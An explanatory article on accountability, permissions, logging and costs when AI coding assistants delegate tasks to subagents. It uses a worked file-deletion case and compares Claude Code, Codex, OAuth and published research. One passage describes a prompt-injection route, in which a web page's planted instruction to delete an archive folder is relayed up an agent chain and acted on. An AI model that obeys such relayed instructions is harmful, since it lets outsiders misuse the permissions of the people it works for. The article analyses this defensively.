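# Accountability and Logging When AI Assistants Delegate to Other Models

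## What happens when one AI assistant hands a request to another

Delegation between AI assistants is the practice of one assistant giving another a task. The assistant that receives a person's request writes a message to a second model instead of doing the work itself, and the second model may write to a third. Coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI both work this way. Delegation raises a problem of accountability because, when something goes wrong far down the chain, someone has to find out what happened and decide who is responsible. How hard this is depends a good deal on the details of how the software passes text between models.

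### From model to agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a folder or delete a file. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the harness, meaning all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next.

The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the request and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run, such as "list files" or "delete file". The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness reads the tool call, checks that the settings allow the action, runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer instead of another tool call.

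An agent is a language model that runs in such a loop, so that it can act as well as answer. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it almost identically: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." OpenAI has used a looser definition, a system that can work independently on behalf of the user, which Willison finds too vague. The narrower definition is more useful for accountability because it shows where the action takes place. When an agent deletes a file, for example, the model proposes the deletion and the harness performs it. The harness also holds the agent's permissions (the actions and data it lets the agent use) and any surviving record of the deletion.

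### What crosses at the handoff, and what comes back

An agent starts another agent through a tool call, just as it does to delete a file. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, this tool is called Agent. The model writes a prompt describing the job in a few lines or paragraphs, and the harness starts a second loop with that prompt as the task. The new agent, called a subagent, does the task and reports back to the agent that started it. An agent that assigns tasks to others and collects their results is an orchestrator. A handoff is the transfer of a task from one agent to another.

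Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents on the Claude Code harness states that the prompt is the only content a parent agent passes to a subagent. The subagent normally sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the parent has already read. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists what the harness also loads for the subagent: a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task), some facts about the working directory and, for most subagents, the project's instruction files, where a team writes down rules for every session. A rule in one of those files therefore usually reaches the subagent automatically, but a rule typed into the chat reaches it only if the parent includes it in the prompt. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that has to reach the subagent.

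When a user picks a subagent by name, the user's message still goes to Claude, which writes the subagent's task from it. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation and so sees everything the user typed.

A subagent returns only its final message to the parent; its tool calls and their results stay in its own context. The parent may then condense that message further before the user reads anything. Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. The report is rewritten at each layer, so details of what the lowest subagent did can be lost before they reach the user.

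The user may not have asked the assistant to delegate. Claude can decide when to delegate, and Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 model does so more readily than earlier ones, so Claude Code's standard system prompt instructs that model not to start subagents unless asked. According to OpenAI's current documentation, ChatGPT Work, its assistant for longer tasks, waits for an explicit request at most settings but can delegate unprompted at the highest one, Ultra.

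Each agent in the sequence also needs some way to identify its principals, the parties whose instructions it should act on. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, names three kinds: Anthropic itself, operators (companies and individuals who access the model through its programming interface, typically to build products) and users. Whether a party counts as an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, and an AI can fill either role. A Claude orchestrator acts as operator, user, or both for its subagents, and anything they send back to it counts as information, not instructions.

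A subagent treats text from the assistant that delegated to it as an order, but that assistant treats the subagent's replies only as reports. This is a sensible defence against a subagent that has picked up hostile instructions from a web page, but it doesn't protect a subagent that receives a faulty order. The order comes from the subagent's principal, and the subagent has no copy of the original request to compare it with.

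### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is forwarding, in which an agent passes the request on essentially unchanged. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a similar arrangement, in which a triage agent receives a customer's message and transfers the conversation to a billing or refund agent, which then writes the reply. OpenAI reserves the term "handoff" for this pattern and uses "agents as tools" when a manager agent consults a specialist but keeps control of the reply. Repeated forwarding produces a delegation chain, the sequence from the person who asked, through each agent, to the action taken.

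An orchestrator can also split a task among several subagents working in parallel. For a typical request to review code changes, one subagent looks for security risks, one for gaps in the tests and one for maintainability problems, and the orchestrator then merges the findings. Parallel work suits tasks that involve reading better than those that involve writing, and OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends more care when several agents edit code at once, since their edits can conflict.

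In a pipeline of specialists, each stage depends on the one before. OpenAI's newer documentation describes a repair job in which one agent maps the relevant code, a second reproduces the fault in a browser, and a third fixes it. The agents don't have to communicate directly. When Claude Code chains subagents, each returns its result to the main agent, which selects what the next one needs and passes it on.

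A call to another company's agent differs from other calls because the caller cannot see inside that agent. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for such calls. The primary goal stated in Google's early specification was to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the protocol, the caller instead gets a card that states what the other agent can do and how to reach it, an identifier for the task, the states the task passes through, and whatever the task produces. None of these has to reveal whether the other agent delegated further. An employer can keep all the messages if it runs every agent in the chain on its own systems, but if it calls an outside agent, it can keep only its own side of the exchange unless a contract gives it more.

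### Why agents delegate at all

The most common reason to delegate is to keep unneeded text out of the main agent's context, which is the text the model has to work with. OpenAI notes that a session can become less reliable as its context fills with test logs, search results and similar material. A subagent can read that material and return a summary. Delegation can also save time, because independent subtasks can run in parallel and finish when the slowest one does. A subagent can also have instructions written for one kind of job, a shorter list of tools (such as a reviewer that can read documents but not change them), or a cheaper model. Anthropic suggests sending suitable tasks to Haiku, its faster and less expensive model, and OpenAI makes similar suggestions for its own smaller models.

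Most of these benefits come from dividing the work or narrowing the tools, and A does neither if it forwards the whole request to B with the same permissions. Forwarding can still help if B is a better-suited or cheaper model. It also gives B a fresh context, which is a benefit only if the discarded context held nothing the job needed. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, and warns that splitting too early creates more prompts, records and approval points "without necessarily making the workflow better".

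### The shared folder

Suppose an employee asks assistant A to delete every file in a shared folder that nobody has opened for a year, but to keep anything marked for the auditors. A forwards the full request to B, but B's message to C mentions only the folder and the one-year rule. C deletes every file unopened for a year, including those marked for the auditors. All three agents have the employee's permissions, and the employee may delete anything in that folder, so no permission check blocks the deletion. C correctly reports that it has deleted all files unopened for a year. B passes the report to A, and A tells the employee that the clean-up is finished.

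This can happen without malice or an unusual malfunction. B shortened a message, as delegating models ordinarily do, and the part it left out happened to matter. Small differences in the set-up would probably have saved the files. C would have had the rule about auditors if the employer had put it in a standing instruction file that every agent loads, and it would have seen A's full message if B had started it as a fork.

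C might also have stopped to ask. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of human organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that in current AI systems this zone includes nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter. In a chain from A to B to C, small mismatches of intent are therefore passed along while each agent acts as an "unthinking router". They want agents to notice when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to query. A year-old file with an auditor's label on it seems like a good reason to ask, although the instruction C received was not ambiguous.

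Several parties are involved besides the three agents. The employee made the request. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use and sets its permissions. The maker of the assistant product wrote the harness, and so decided whether A can start B and what text B starts with. The AI developers trained the models, and A, B and C may well run on models from different companies. One firm can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that pick up requests in a company's Slack channels and keep working while staff are away. OpenAI is both the AI developer and the product maker for these agents. An employer that builds its own assistant is both deployer and product maker.

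The shared folder case suggests that forwarding a request with the same permissions can do more than add model costs and log records. The employee's permissions did not grow, yet files the employee had asked to keep are gone. On the opposing view, forwarding adds only costs and records because it gives no model new authority: C could delete only what A could have deleted directly, and A only what the employee could. Tomašev and colleagues start from a different premise, that delegation always involves assigning responsibility and authority along with the subtask, and therefore bears on who is accountable for the outcome.

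Knowing which program acted last is not enough to determine who is accountable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility where it did not. The paper describes a log that shows an agent's call to an outside service but not the other agent that set the task, so an investigator can see which agent acted but cannot trace responsibility further back. In the shared folder, such a log would show C deleting the files and make C look responsible, although C was the one agent that did exactly what its instruction required. The exception disappeared in the message from B to C, which an investigator can discover only by comparing that message with the one B received from A. The comparison also clears the employee, who did state the exception. Without it, nobody could tell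 this case from one in which the employee forgot to mention the auditors.

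## What changes when the second model has the same permissions

The view that forwarding adds only costs and records rests on a short argument. Let P be the set of actions that the harness lets assistant A take. If B and C have the same permissions, everything the three agents can do between them is in P, because combining P with itself gives P. The same is true of any number of agents, including those with only some of A's permissions.

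The argument is valid and useful. An employer can find the worst that a chain could do to the shared folder by looking up what A may do there, however many agents A starts. The argument assumes that no agent in the chain holds a permission that A lacks, and that every action passes through software that enforces the permissions. Real products don't always meet the first assumption. Even when both hold, P is only an outer limit, and it included access to the auditors' files.

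### What can change inside the limit

Suppose the shared folder holds 1,000 files, of which 400 have not been opened for a year, and the auditors have marked 30 of those 400. The employee may delete any of the 1,000 files but asked to delete only the 370 unmarked ones that had not been opened. C deleted all 400. No permission check could have caught the 30 wrong deletions, because the employee's permissions covered every file in the folder. Only the wording of the employee's request limited the deletion to the 370 files, and B changed that wording.

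Each agent also works from a different context. C did not have the employee's message, and a subagent can also read material that its parent has not, such as a web page with misleading instructions.

The model's competence can also change. In Claude Code, when one subagent starts another, the new one runs on its parent's model by default. If the main conversation uses Opus, a more capable model, and starts a reviewer on the cheaper Haiku, every agent the reviewer starts will normally run on Haiku too. The reviewer and its agents still get their permissions from the main conversation, so a user who relaxed those permissions after watching Opus handle a task well has also relaxed them for Haiku.

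Permission rules mostly apply to one action at a time, so they don't limit how many actions an agent takes. Anthropic lets Claude Code run 20 subagents at once by default and sets no limit on the total over a session. A single agent working through the folder file by file might come across the auditors' mark early and stop to ask about it. Twenty subagents with 20 files each could finish the job before any of them asked.

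A defender of the argument can correctly answer that one agent working alone makes the same kinds of mistake. A could have overlooked the exception itself, particularly late in a long session, and a subagent with a short, clear prompt may sometimes follow instructions better than a main agent whose context is full of test logs. But when A does the deleting, the employee's own words are usually still in its context. C never had them, so it couldn't have found the exception however carefully it read its instructions. The argument about P can't settle whether delegation makes such errors more or less common overall, which is an empirical question.

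### How often a restriction survives

If each handoff preserves a given restriction with probability p, independently of the others, the restriction survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95, that is 0.90 after two handoffs, as in the shared folder case, and 0.60 after ten. A request with several restrictions is more likely to lose at least one. Five restrictions passing through two handoffs create ten chances to lose one, so all five survive with probability 0.60.

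The value 0.95 is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.99, a restriction survives ten handoffs with probability 0.90. Ten nested handoffs is also more than current defaults allow. Claude Code stops at three layers below the main conversation, where p = 0.95 gives a probability of 0.86.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Some restrictions are probably much easier to lose than others. Suppose half of them always survive a handoff, because they are prominent or sit in a standing instruction file, and the other half survive with probability 0.90. The average for one handoff is still 0.95, but the averages for longer chains come out differently:

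| Handoffs | Every restriction at 0.95 | Half at 1.00, half at 0.90 | The weaker half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

After ten handoffs, the mixed case looks better on average, but the weaker restrictions are still in place only about a third of the time. An exception added at the end of a request, like the one for the auditors, is plausibly one of the weaker restrictions.

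Losses could also become more likely further down the chain. "Keep anything marked for the auditors, who arrive on Monday" might shrink to "keep audit files", and an agent that reads the short version has less reason to think the instruction is important enough to repeat. But an agent can also recover a lost restriction. For example, C might have found the auditors' mark on a file and worked out what it meant.

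The risk from parallel agents depends partly on whether they share a prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has an experimental feature that starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, all from a single instruction template. If a template for ten workers has a 0.95 probability of including the restriction, there is a 0.05 probability that all ten workers lack it. If ten prompts were written separately, each with the same 0.95 probability, the chance that all of them included the restriction would be only 0.60, but all ten would almost never omit it. A shared template therefore omits the restriction less often, but each omission does more damage because it affects every worker.

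Researchers could measure the real rate by planting a known restriction in a request and checking whether it appears in the prompt at each layer, counting each kind of restriction separately. They would also have to record how often the last agent obeys a restriction that reaches it, because the calculation above assumes it always does.

### What a subagent inherits in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a subagent's permissions depend mainly on its list of tools and its permission mode, a setting that determines which tool calls run without the user's approval.

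By default, a subagent gets the main conversation's tools, minus a short list that Claude Code withholds from every subagent except a fork. That list includes the tool for asking the user a question, and adding the tool to the subagent's definition file doesn't restore it. If the shared folder chain had run in Claude Code, C could not have asked the employee directly about the auditors' files. It could only have raised the matter with another agent or in its final report.

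A subagent takes on the main conversation's permission mode unless its definition sets another. Whether Claude Code respects the definition depends on the mode of the main conversation:

- If the main conversation skips approval prompts ("bypassPermissions"), accepts file edits without asking ("acceptEdits") or leaves the decision to a classifier ("auto"), the subagent runs in that same mode, whatever its definition specifies.
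- If the main conversation is in plan mode, which is for working out a plan before changing anything, an ordinary subagent stays in plan mode too.
- If the main conversation is in the default mode, which asks the user, or in one that refuses instead of asking ("dontAsk"), the subagent's own setting applies. It can't switch to bypassPermissions this way, and it can use auto only where that mode is available to it.

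Under these rules, a subagent can't have a stricter mode than a permissive main conversation. If a company sets its reviewing subagent to ask before each edit, that safeguard no longer applies when somebody runs the main conversation in bypassPermissions. A subagent can have a looser mode in at least one case. When the main conversation is in default mode, a subagent whose definition specifies acceptEdits can change files without asking, although the main agent would have to ask.

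A subagent can also have tools that its parent lacks, which breaks the first premise of the argument about P. Its definition can connect it to a server that supplies extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software, without connecting the main conversation to that server. Anthropic recommends this as a way to keep long tool descriptions out of the main context, but it also lets the main agent delegate tasks that it couldn't do itself. For security reasons, however, Claude Code ignores any MCP servers or permission mode specified in the definition of a subagent that comes from a plug-in.

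The shared permissions can also grow during a session. When a background subagent needs approval for a tool call, the user can grant it for the rest of the session, and Claude Code then applies the grant to the main conversation too.

Users can restrict a subagent's tools by listing the ones it may have or the ones it may not. According to Anthropic, the subagent works without any tool the user excludes and sees no error. The lists apply only to whole tools, so putting one shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) on the list of forbidden tools removes the subagent's access to the shell altogether. If a user removes only the tools for writing and editing files, the subagent may still be able to delete files with a shell command.

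Hooks, which are scripts that run before a tool call and can block it, give finer control. In Anthropic's example, a subagent may query a database but not change it, so a script inspects every command and stops any that would write data. The employer could have used a similar script to block the deletion of any file with the auditors' mark, whatever C's prompt said. A rule enforced this way doesn't get weaker with each handoff, because it doesn't depend on models repeating it in their messages.

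### How Codex compares

Codex controls its agents partly through a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can read and change. According to OpenAI, subagents inherit the current sandbox policy. A subagent's definition file can set a different policy, such as read-only, but any choice the user has made during the session overrides the file. As in Claude Code, a user who loosens the main agent's controls can therefore undo a restriction on a subagent without changing the subagent's settings.

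The two products differ more in how many levels of delegation they allow. By default, Codex lets the main agent start subagents but doesn't let those subagents start others, so B could not have delegated to C.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a team of agents maps some code, reproduces a fault in a browser and repairs it. The mapping agent runs in a read-only sandbox, so it can't change the code even if it misunderstands its job. The browser agent is told not to edit application code, but its sandbox lets it write to the workspace, so only the model's compliance prevents such edits in that configuration. The instruction is at least in the agent's definition file, so the agent receives it every time without relying on the orchestrator to repeat it.

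### The confused deputy

A different problem appears when a program can do things that its user cannot. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, which translates users' code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX of statistics on which language features people used, so the programmers had given it permission to write to files there.

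Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to write statistics with its own permission and debugging output with the user's, but the operating system could not tell which permission a given request relied on. Checking file names inside the compiler could not solve the problem, because users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories and SYSX held other sensitive files. The programmers then added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

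Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without permission to change the billing records would have had no capability for them.

The shared folder is not a confused deputy case, because the employee and all three agents have permission to delete the same files. Nobody used C to do something they couldn't have done themselves. It would be a confused deputy case if C were a company-wide records agent that had access to every department's folders and acted on messages without checking who made the original request. An employee in sales could then have finance files deleted, by accident or on purpose, and the storage system would check only that C had permission.

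The problem can still occur when every model in the chain has the same permissions, because text can enter the chain from outside. For example, B might read a web page that includes an instruction to delete the archive folder, and repeat the instruction in its report to A. If A carries it out, the page's author, who has no permissions in the company, has in effect used A's permissions. The argument about P still holds, since A did nothing outside P, but it doesn't cover who chooses among the actions in P, and in this case the page's author did.

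Anthropic built a partial defence against this into Claude Code. Before Claude reads a subagent's final report, the harness scans it for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. If it finds any, it adds a warning but doesn't remove anything. The scan doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, and Anthropic cautions that it is no substitute for limiting what a subagent can reach. An ordinary sentence about deleting an archive folder would probably pass without a warning.

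### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

In the shared folder task, B gave C the name of a folder, and C applied its own broad permission to everything inside. Hardy's remedy suggests that A could instead have listed the 370 files and passed on permission to delete only those. C could not then have deleted the auditors' files, however B worded the message. If every agent in a chain passes on only the permissions the next one needs, C's permissions lie within B's, and B's within A's.

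However, the list has to be right, so it matters which model makes it. When permissions are narrowed late in a chain, a mistake in the wording can carry over into the permissions. A still had the exception for the auditors when it delegated. If B had made the list after losing that exception, the list would have included all 400 files.

Current settings are also too coarse for this. In Claude Code, a tool list is part of a definition file that somebody wrote in advance for a type of job. C can't do its job without a way to delete files, and the list can't specify which files. A hook can, but somebody has to foresee the exception and write the script.

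Very narrow permissions also have a drawback. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends keeping access to a minimum, but it also warns that users could get into the habit of approving everything if a scope requires constant confirmation.

Splitting P among several agents protects less than it might seem to if the agents can pass text to one another. Suppose one agent can read salary records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records. Neither can leak salaries alone, but the first can put them in a message to the second, which can email them out. An employer still has to combine the permissions of all its agents to judge what the whole chain could do.

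### Access tokens that name the user and the agent

Agents also have to pass permissions along when they use outside services. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service on a person's behalf. The program receives an access token, a credential it sends with its requests. If A passes the employee's access token to B, and B passes it to C, the storage service receives requests in the employee's name, with no indication that any agent was involved.

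RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2020, provides a way to keep both names. B sends the server that issues access tokens one credential for the employee and another for itself. The server returns a new access token that identifies B as the actor and the employee as the person B is acting for. If C repeats the exchange, its access token lists C as the current actor and can list B, inside that entry, as an earlier one. B and C can also request narrower access in each exchange, though the server's policy determines what it grants.

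The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new access token names only the employee. The service can therefore identify the agents only if the deployer sets up the exchange to name them. Even then, access decisions may depend on the current actor but not on earlier ones, which are included only as information. The list of earlier agents helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't restrict what C can do.

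For the company-wide records agent, naming the employee would remove much of the danger, because the storage service could refuse any deletion that the employee had no right to make. It would change nothing in the original shared folder case, because the employee had the right to delete the auditors' files and had only asked for them to stay. An access token usually describes broad permissions, such as changing files in a certain place, and has no standard field for an exception mentioned in a chat.

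### Whose instructions count

AI developers also give their models rules about whose instructions to follow. As the previous section explained, a Claude orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its subagents and treats their replies only as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* limits the trust an operator can give a user to the operator's own level, which resembles the argument about P.

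That limit doesn't clearly carry over to delegation. Anthropic assigns trust by role in the conversation, and by default it gives operators somewhat more latitude than users. Suppose a user asks A for something, and A writes the request into the standing instructions of a subagent. The subagent may treat the user's request as an operator's instruction and give it more benefit of the doubt. The request then carries more weight even though no permission has changed, and A's judgment is the main check on whether it should.

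OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. But the application, not the model, labels each message with its source. If a harness labels A's message to B as a user message, B should treat it as a user's instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that a model in an outside developer's application can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. B may be unable to tell whether a person wrote its instructions.

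The rules are firmer about approvals. Suppose B tells C that the employee has approved the deletion. In Claude Code, a subagent follows directions from the agent that started it, but Anthropic specifies that no agent's message can count as the user's answer to a pending approval request or change a subagent's permission settings. Claims of approval that come back up the chain have no authority either, and Claude Code labels subagent reports accordingly. The software enforces this only where it would have asked for approval in the first place. If C is in a mode that lets deletions through without asking, B's claim can still affect what the model decides to do. (How well approval requests work as a form of oversight is a matter for a later section.)

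OpenAI's Model Spec takes much the same position. It requires an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Only the original user or developer can approve a change to the scope, so B's claim that the employee had agreed to more would not be enough, even if widening the scope seemed to be in the employee's interest. The Model Spec also lists starting subagents as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and deception, and prohibits it unless an applicable instruction authorises it. OpenAI evidently thinks delegation can be risky even when the permissions stay the same. It concedes, however, that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

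Rules about approvals guard against an agent that claims more authority than it has, but B passed on fewer restrictions than it received. OpenAI also requires an assistant that delegates to make sure that its subagents, and any subagents of theirs, work within the same scope and respect later changes to it, including an order to stop. OpenAI suggests a partly structured record of the scope, with fields for the permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and further details in ordinary prose. The last field could hold the exception for the auditors. C would receive the exception if the harness copied the record unaltered from A to B to C, but if each model wrote a new version for the next, the exception could be left out, as it was from B's message.

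## What each handoff costs

Permissions don't limit how much a chain of agents can spend. Each agent makes its own model calls, and AI developers usually charge for these by the token, a unit of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. (These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens in the previous section.) Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes.

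### An agent that only forwards

Suppose B does nothing except pass the request to C and pass C's report back to A. B needs two model calls for this. In the first, it reads its system prompt (s tokens, including the descriptions of its tools) and the request (r), and writes a task message for C (m). In the second, it reads all of that again along with C's report (u), and writes a reply to A (v). The repetition is necessary because the harness resends the whole context with every call. The totals are:

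- input: (s + r) + (s + r + m + u) = 2s + 2r + m + u
- output: m + v

With s = 10,000, r = 500, m = 500, u = 800 and v = 800, B reads 22,300 tokens and writes 1,300. At illustrative prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, B costs $0.089 for input and $0.026 for output, or about $0.115 in total. The system prompt, which is read twice, makes up nearly 90% of the input, so a shorter request would hardly reduce the cost.

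If C's own work costs the same, A alone would cost $0.115 and the chain A, B, C would cost $0.346. The chain is three times as expensive only because the job is so small. If C's work cost $5, A and B would add $0.23, or less than 5%. These figures exclude log storage and human reviewers' time.

Many models also write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for it as output. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) found that reasoning made up 82% of a Gemini model's output in a customer-service test. At that proportion, B would write about 5,900 hidden tokens in addition to its 1,300 visible ones, and would cost $0.23. But forwarding a message presumably takes less thought than rebooking a flight. The model in that test also read about 17 tokens for each one it wrote, including reasoning. B has the same ratio in the example,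 so $0.115 may not be far off.

### What caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. Let d be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal input price. B's second call repeats the s + r tokens of its first, so the input bill falls from the price of 22,300 normal tokens to that of 11,800 + 10,500d. If other agents have recently used the same system prompt, B's first call can also read the prompt from the cache. The table assumes d = 0.1 and ignores any extra charge for writing to the cache.

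| | One forwarding agent | Chain A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.115 | $0.346 |
| Second call reuses the first | $0.077 | $0.232 |
| System prompt already cached too | $0.041 | $0.124 |

The chain still costs three times as much as one agent, but the amounts are much smaller. Output becomes the largest cost because caching doesn't reduce it. An estimate that ignores caching can be much too high. Yang and Shi calculated that charging all input at the full rate would have overstated the cost of their Gemini agent by 42%. But caches expire, so B's second call may cost the full price if C takes too long.

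Two agents can share a cache only if their prompts begin identically. A fork meets this condition because it is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Anthropic says that a fork therefore costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same context. At d = 0.1, reading a 40,000-token conversation costs a fork $0.016 per call. Reading a fresh subagent's new 10,000-token system prompt costs $0.04 the first time and $0.004 on each later call. The total costs are equal after three calls, and after that the fork costs more, unless the fresh subagent has to spend tokens gathering context that the fork already has. In the shared folder case, a cent or two per call would have been a small cost for making sure that C saw the exception for the auditors.

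### Waiting time and growing trees

Forwarding also takes time, because B can't reply until C has finished. If each call takes two seconds to start and then produces 50 tokens a second, B spends 12 seconds writing its message to C and 18 seconds writing its reply to A, so two forwarding agents add a minute to the job.

Parallel agents can save time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five subagents at once, each of which uses several tools at once. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries.

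Costs can grow quickly if the subagents delegate too. If each agent starts three others, down to three levels below the first agent, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. With five subagents each, it would have 156. In the tree of 40, the 13 agents that delegate each write three task messages and read three reports, so at the prices above and without caching they cost about $0.146 each, or $1.89 together. The 27 at the bottom cost $3.11, for a total of $5.00.

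Whether that is good value depends on the task. If there are 27 separate jobs, coordination accounts for 38% of the cost, and the tree could finish in about three minutes if all the agents on each level ran in parallel. One agent doing the jobs in sequence would need more than 13 minutes. But if a single agent could have done everything in two calls, the tree costs 43 times as much as necessary. Anthropic found that early versions of its research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so its engineers added scaling rules to the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

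### Limits on depth, concurrency and spending

A rule in a prompt depends on the model following it, so harnesses also set limits in software. Claude Code's default depth limit of three layers would allow the entire tree of 40. At the limit, the harness withholds the tool for starting subagents, so an ordinary subagent there has to do the work itself. A user can change the limit, and a setting of 1 stops subagents from delegating. But a depth limit doesn't control how many subagents each agent starts.

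The concurrency limit, 20 running subagents by default, mostly controls how fast a session spends money. Anthropic explains that when a session reaches the limit, the next attempt to start a subagent fails and returns an instruction not to retry. If subagents count as running while they wait for their own subagents, the 12 in the two middle levels of the tree would leave room for only eight of the 27 at the bottom. The agents that couldn't delegate would have to do the work themselves or leave it undone. Resumed subagents skip the check, so the number running can exceed 20. Users can also limit the number of turns a subagent takes. When a subagent reaches that limit, Claude Code marks its result as partial, and Claude can resume it, which lets the spending continue.

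A spending cap applies to the total directly. OpenAI's suggested record of an assistant's scope has a field for maximum cost, but a number in a message restrains an agent only if some software counts the tokens. Yang and Shi built such a counter for a team of three agents:

1. All the agents draw on one budget of output tokens for each conversation.
2. Before each call, the harness reserves tokens from what remains, and the model can't write more than that.
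3. When little remains, the harness adds a notice to wrap up and allows only messages to the customer.
4. When too little remains for a typical call, the harness ends the conversation. If the limit cuts off a tool call halfway, the harness charges for the tokens but doesn't run the tool.

A shared budget is more flexible than a fixed share for each agent, because an agent with a hard task can use what the others don't need. But it can still run out before the work is done. Depending on the model and task type, between 15% and 68% of the team's conversations ended because the budget ran out, and these succeeded less often than the ones that finished. In the shared folder, a cap that took effect halfway through the deletions would leave some files deleted and others not, with no final report listing which. For jobs like this, it seems safer to estimate how much of the budget the job will need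 before deleting anything than to rely on a cap to stop the work.

### What researchers have measured

Several agents usually use more tokens than one, so comparing their results means little without accounting for token use. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) frames the choice as whether to use a fixed amount of computation to make one agent stronger or to run more agents in parallel.

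Anthropic's 2025 comparison of single-agent and multi-agent systems didn't hold the token budget fixed. In its data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many, nearly quadruple the single-agent figure. On an internal test of research tasks, a team of Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the search, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

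On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from using more tokens. Anthropic largely accepts this, and argues that several agents with separate contexts can make use of more tokens than one agent can. That is a reasonable argument for using several agents to research a broad question, but a weak one for using them to tidy a folder.

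Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of how agents are arranged. They ran 260 combinations of model, task type and arrangement with the same tools and prompts, and gave single agents more rounds of work to make up for a team's parallel effort. Teams scored 0.3% below single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team under an orchestrator scored 0.631, which was 80.8% above a single agent's 0.349, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulation and operations. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% below a single agent.

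The Minecraft result is an example of needless delegation. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary.

Kim and colleagues report that a team under an orchestrator had an overhead of 285%. In one passage they describe such percentages as extra tokens, but the figures match their turn counts, which were 7.2 for a single agent and 27.7 for the team. They also say that all systems averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The overhead therefore probably means that the team took almost four times as many turns, with less reasoning in each.

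They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to help when one agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it solves more. The rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 further cases, but each case had only 20 tasks. The interaction on which the threshold is based was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

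Yang and Shi tested the rule in October 2026 on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. They compared one agent with a team of three built from the same model, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. They set no limit for the single agent, but capped the team's output tokens at four times the number that was enough for three quarters of the single agent's conversations.

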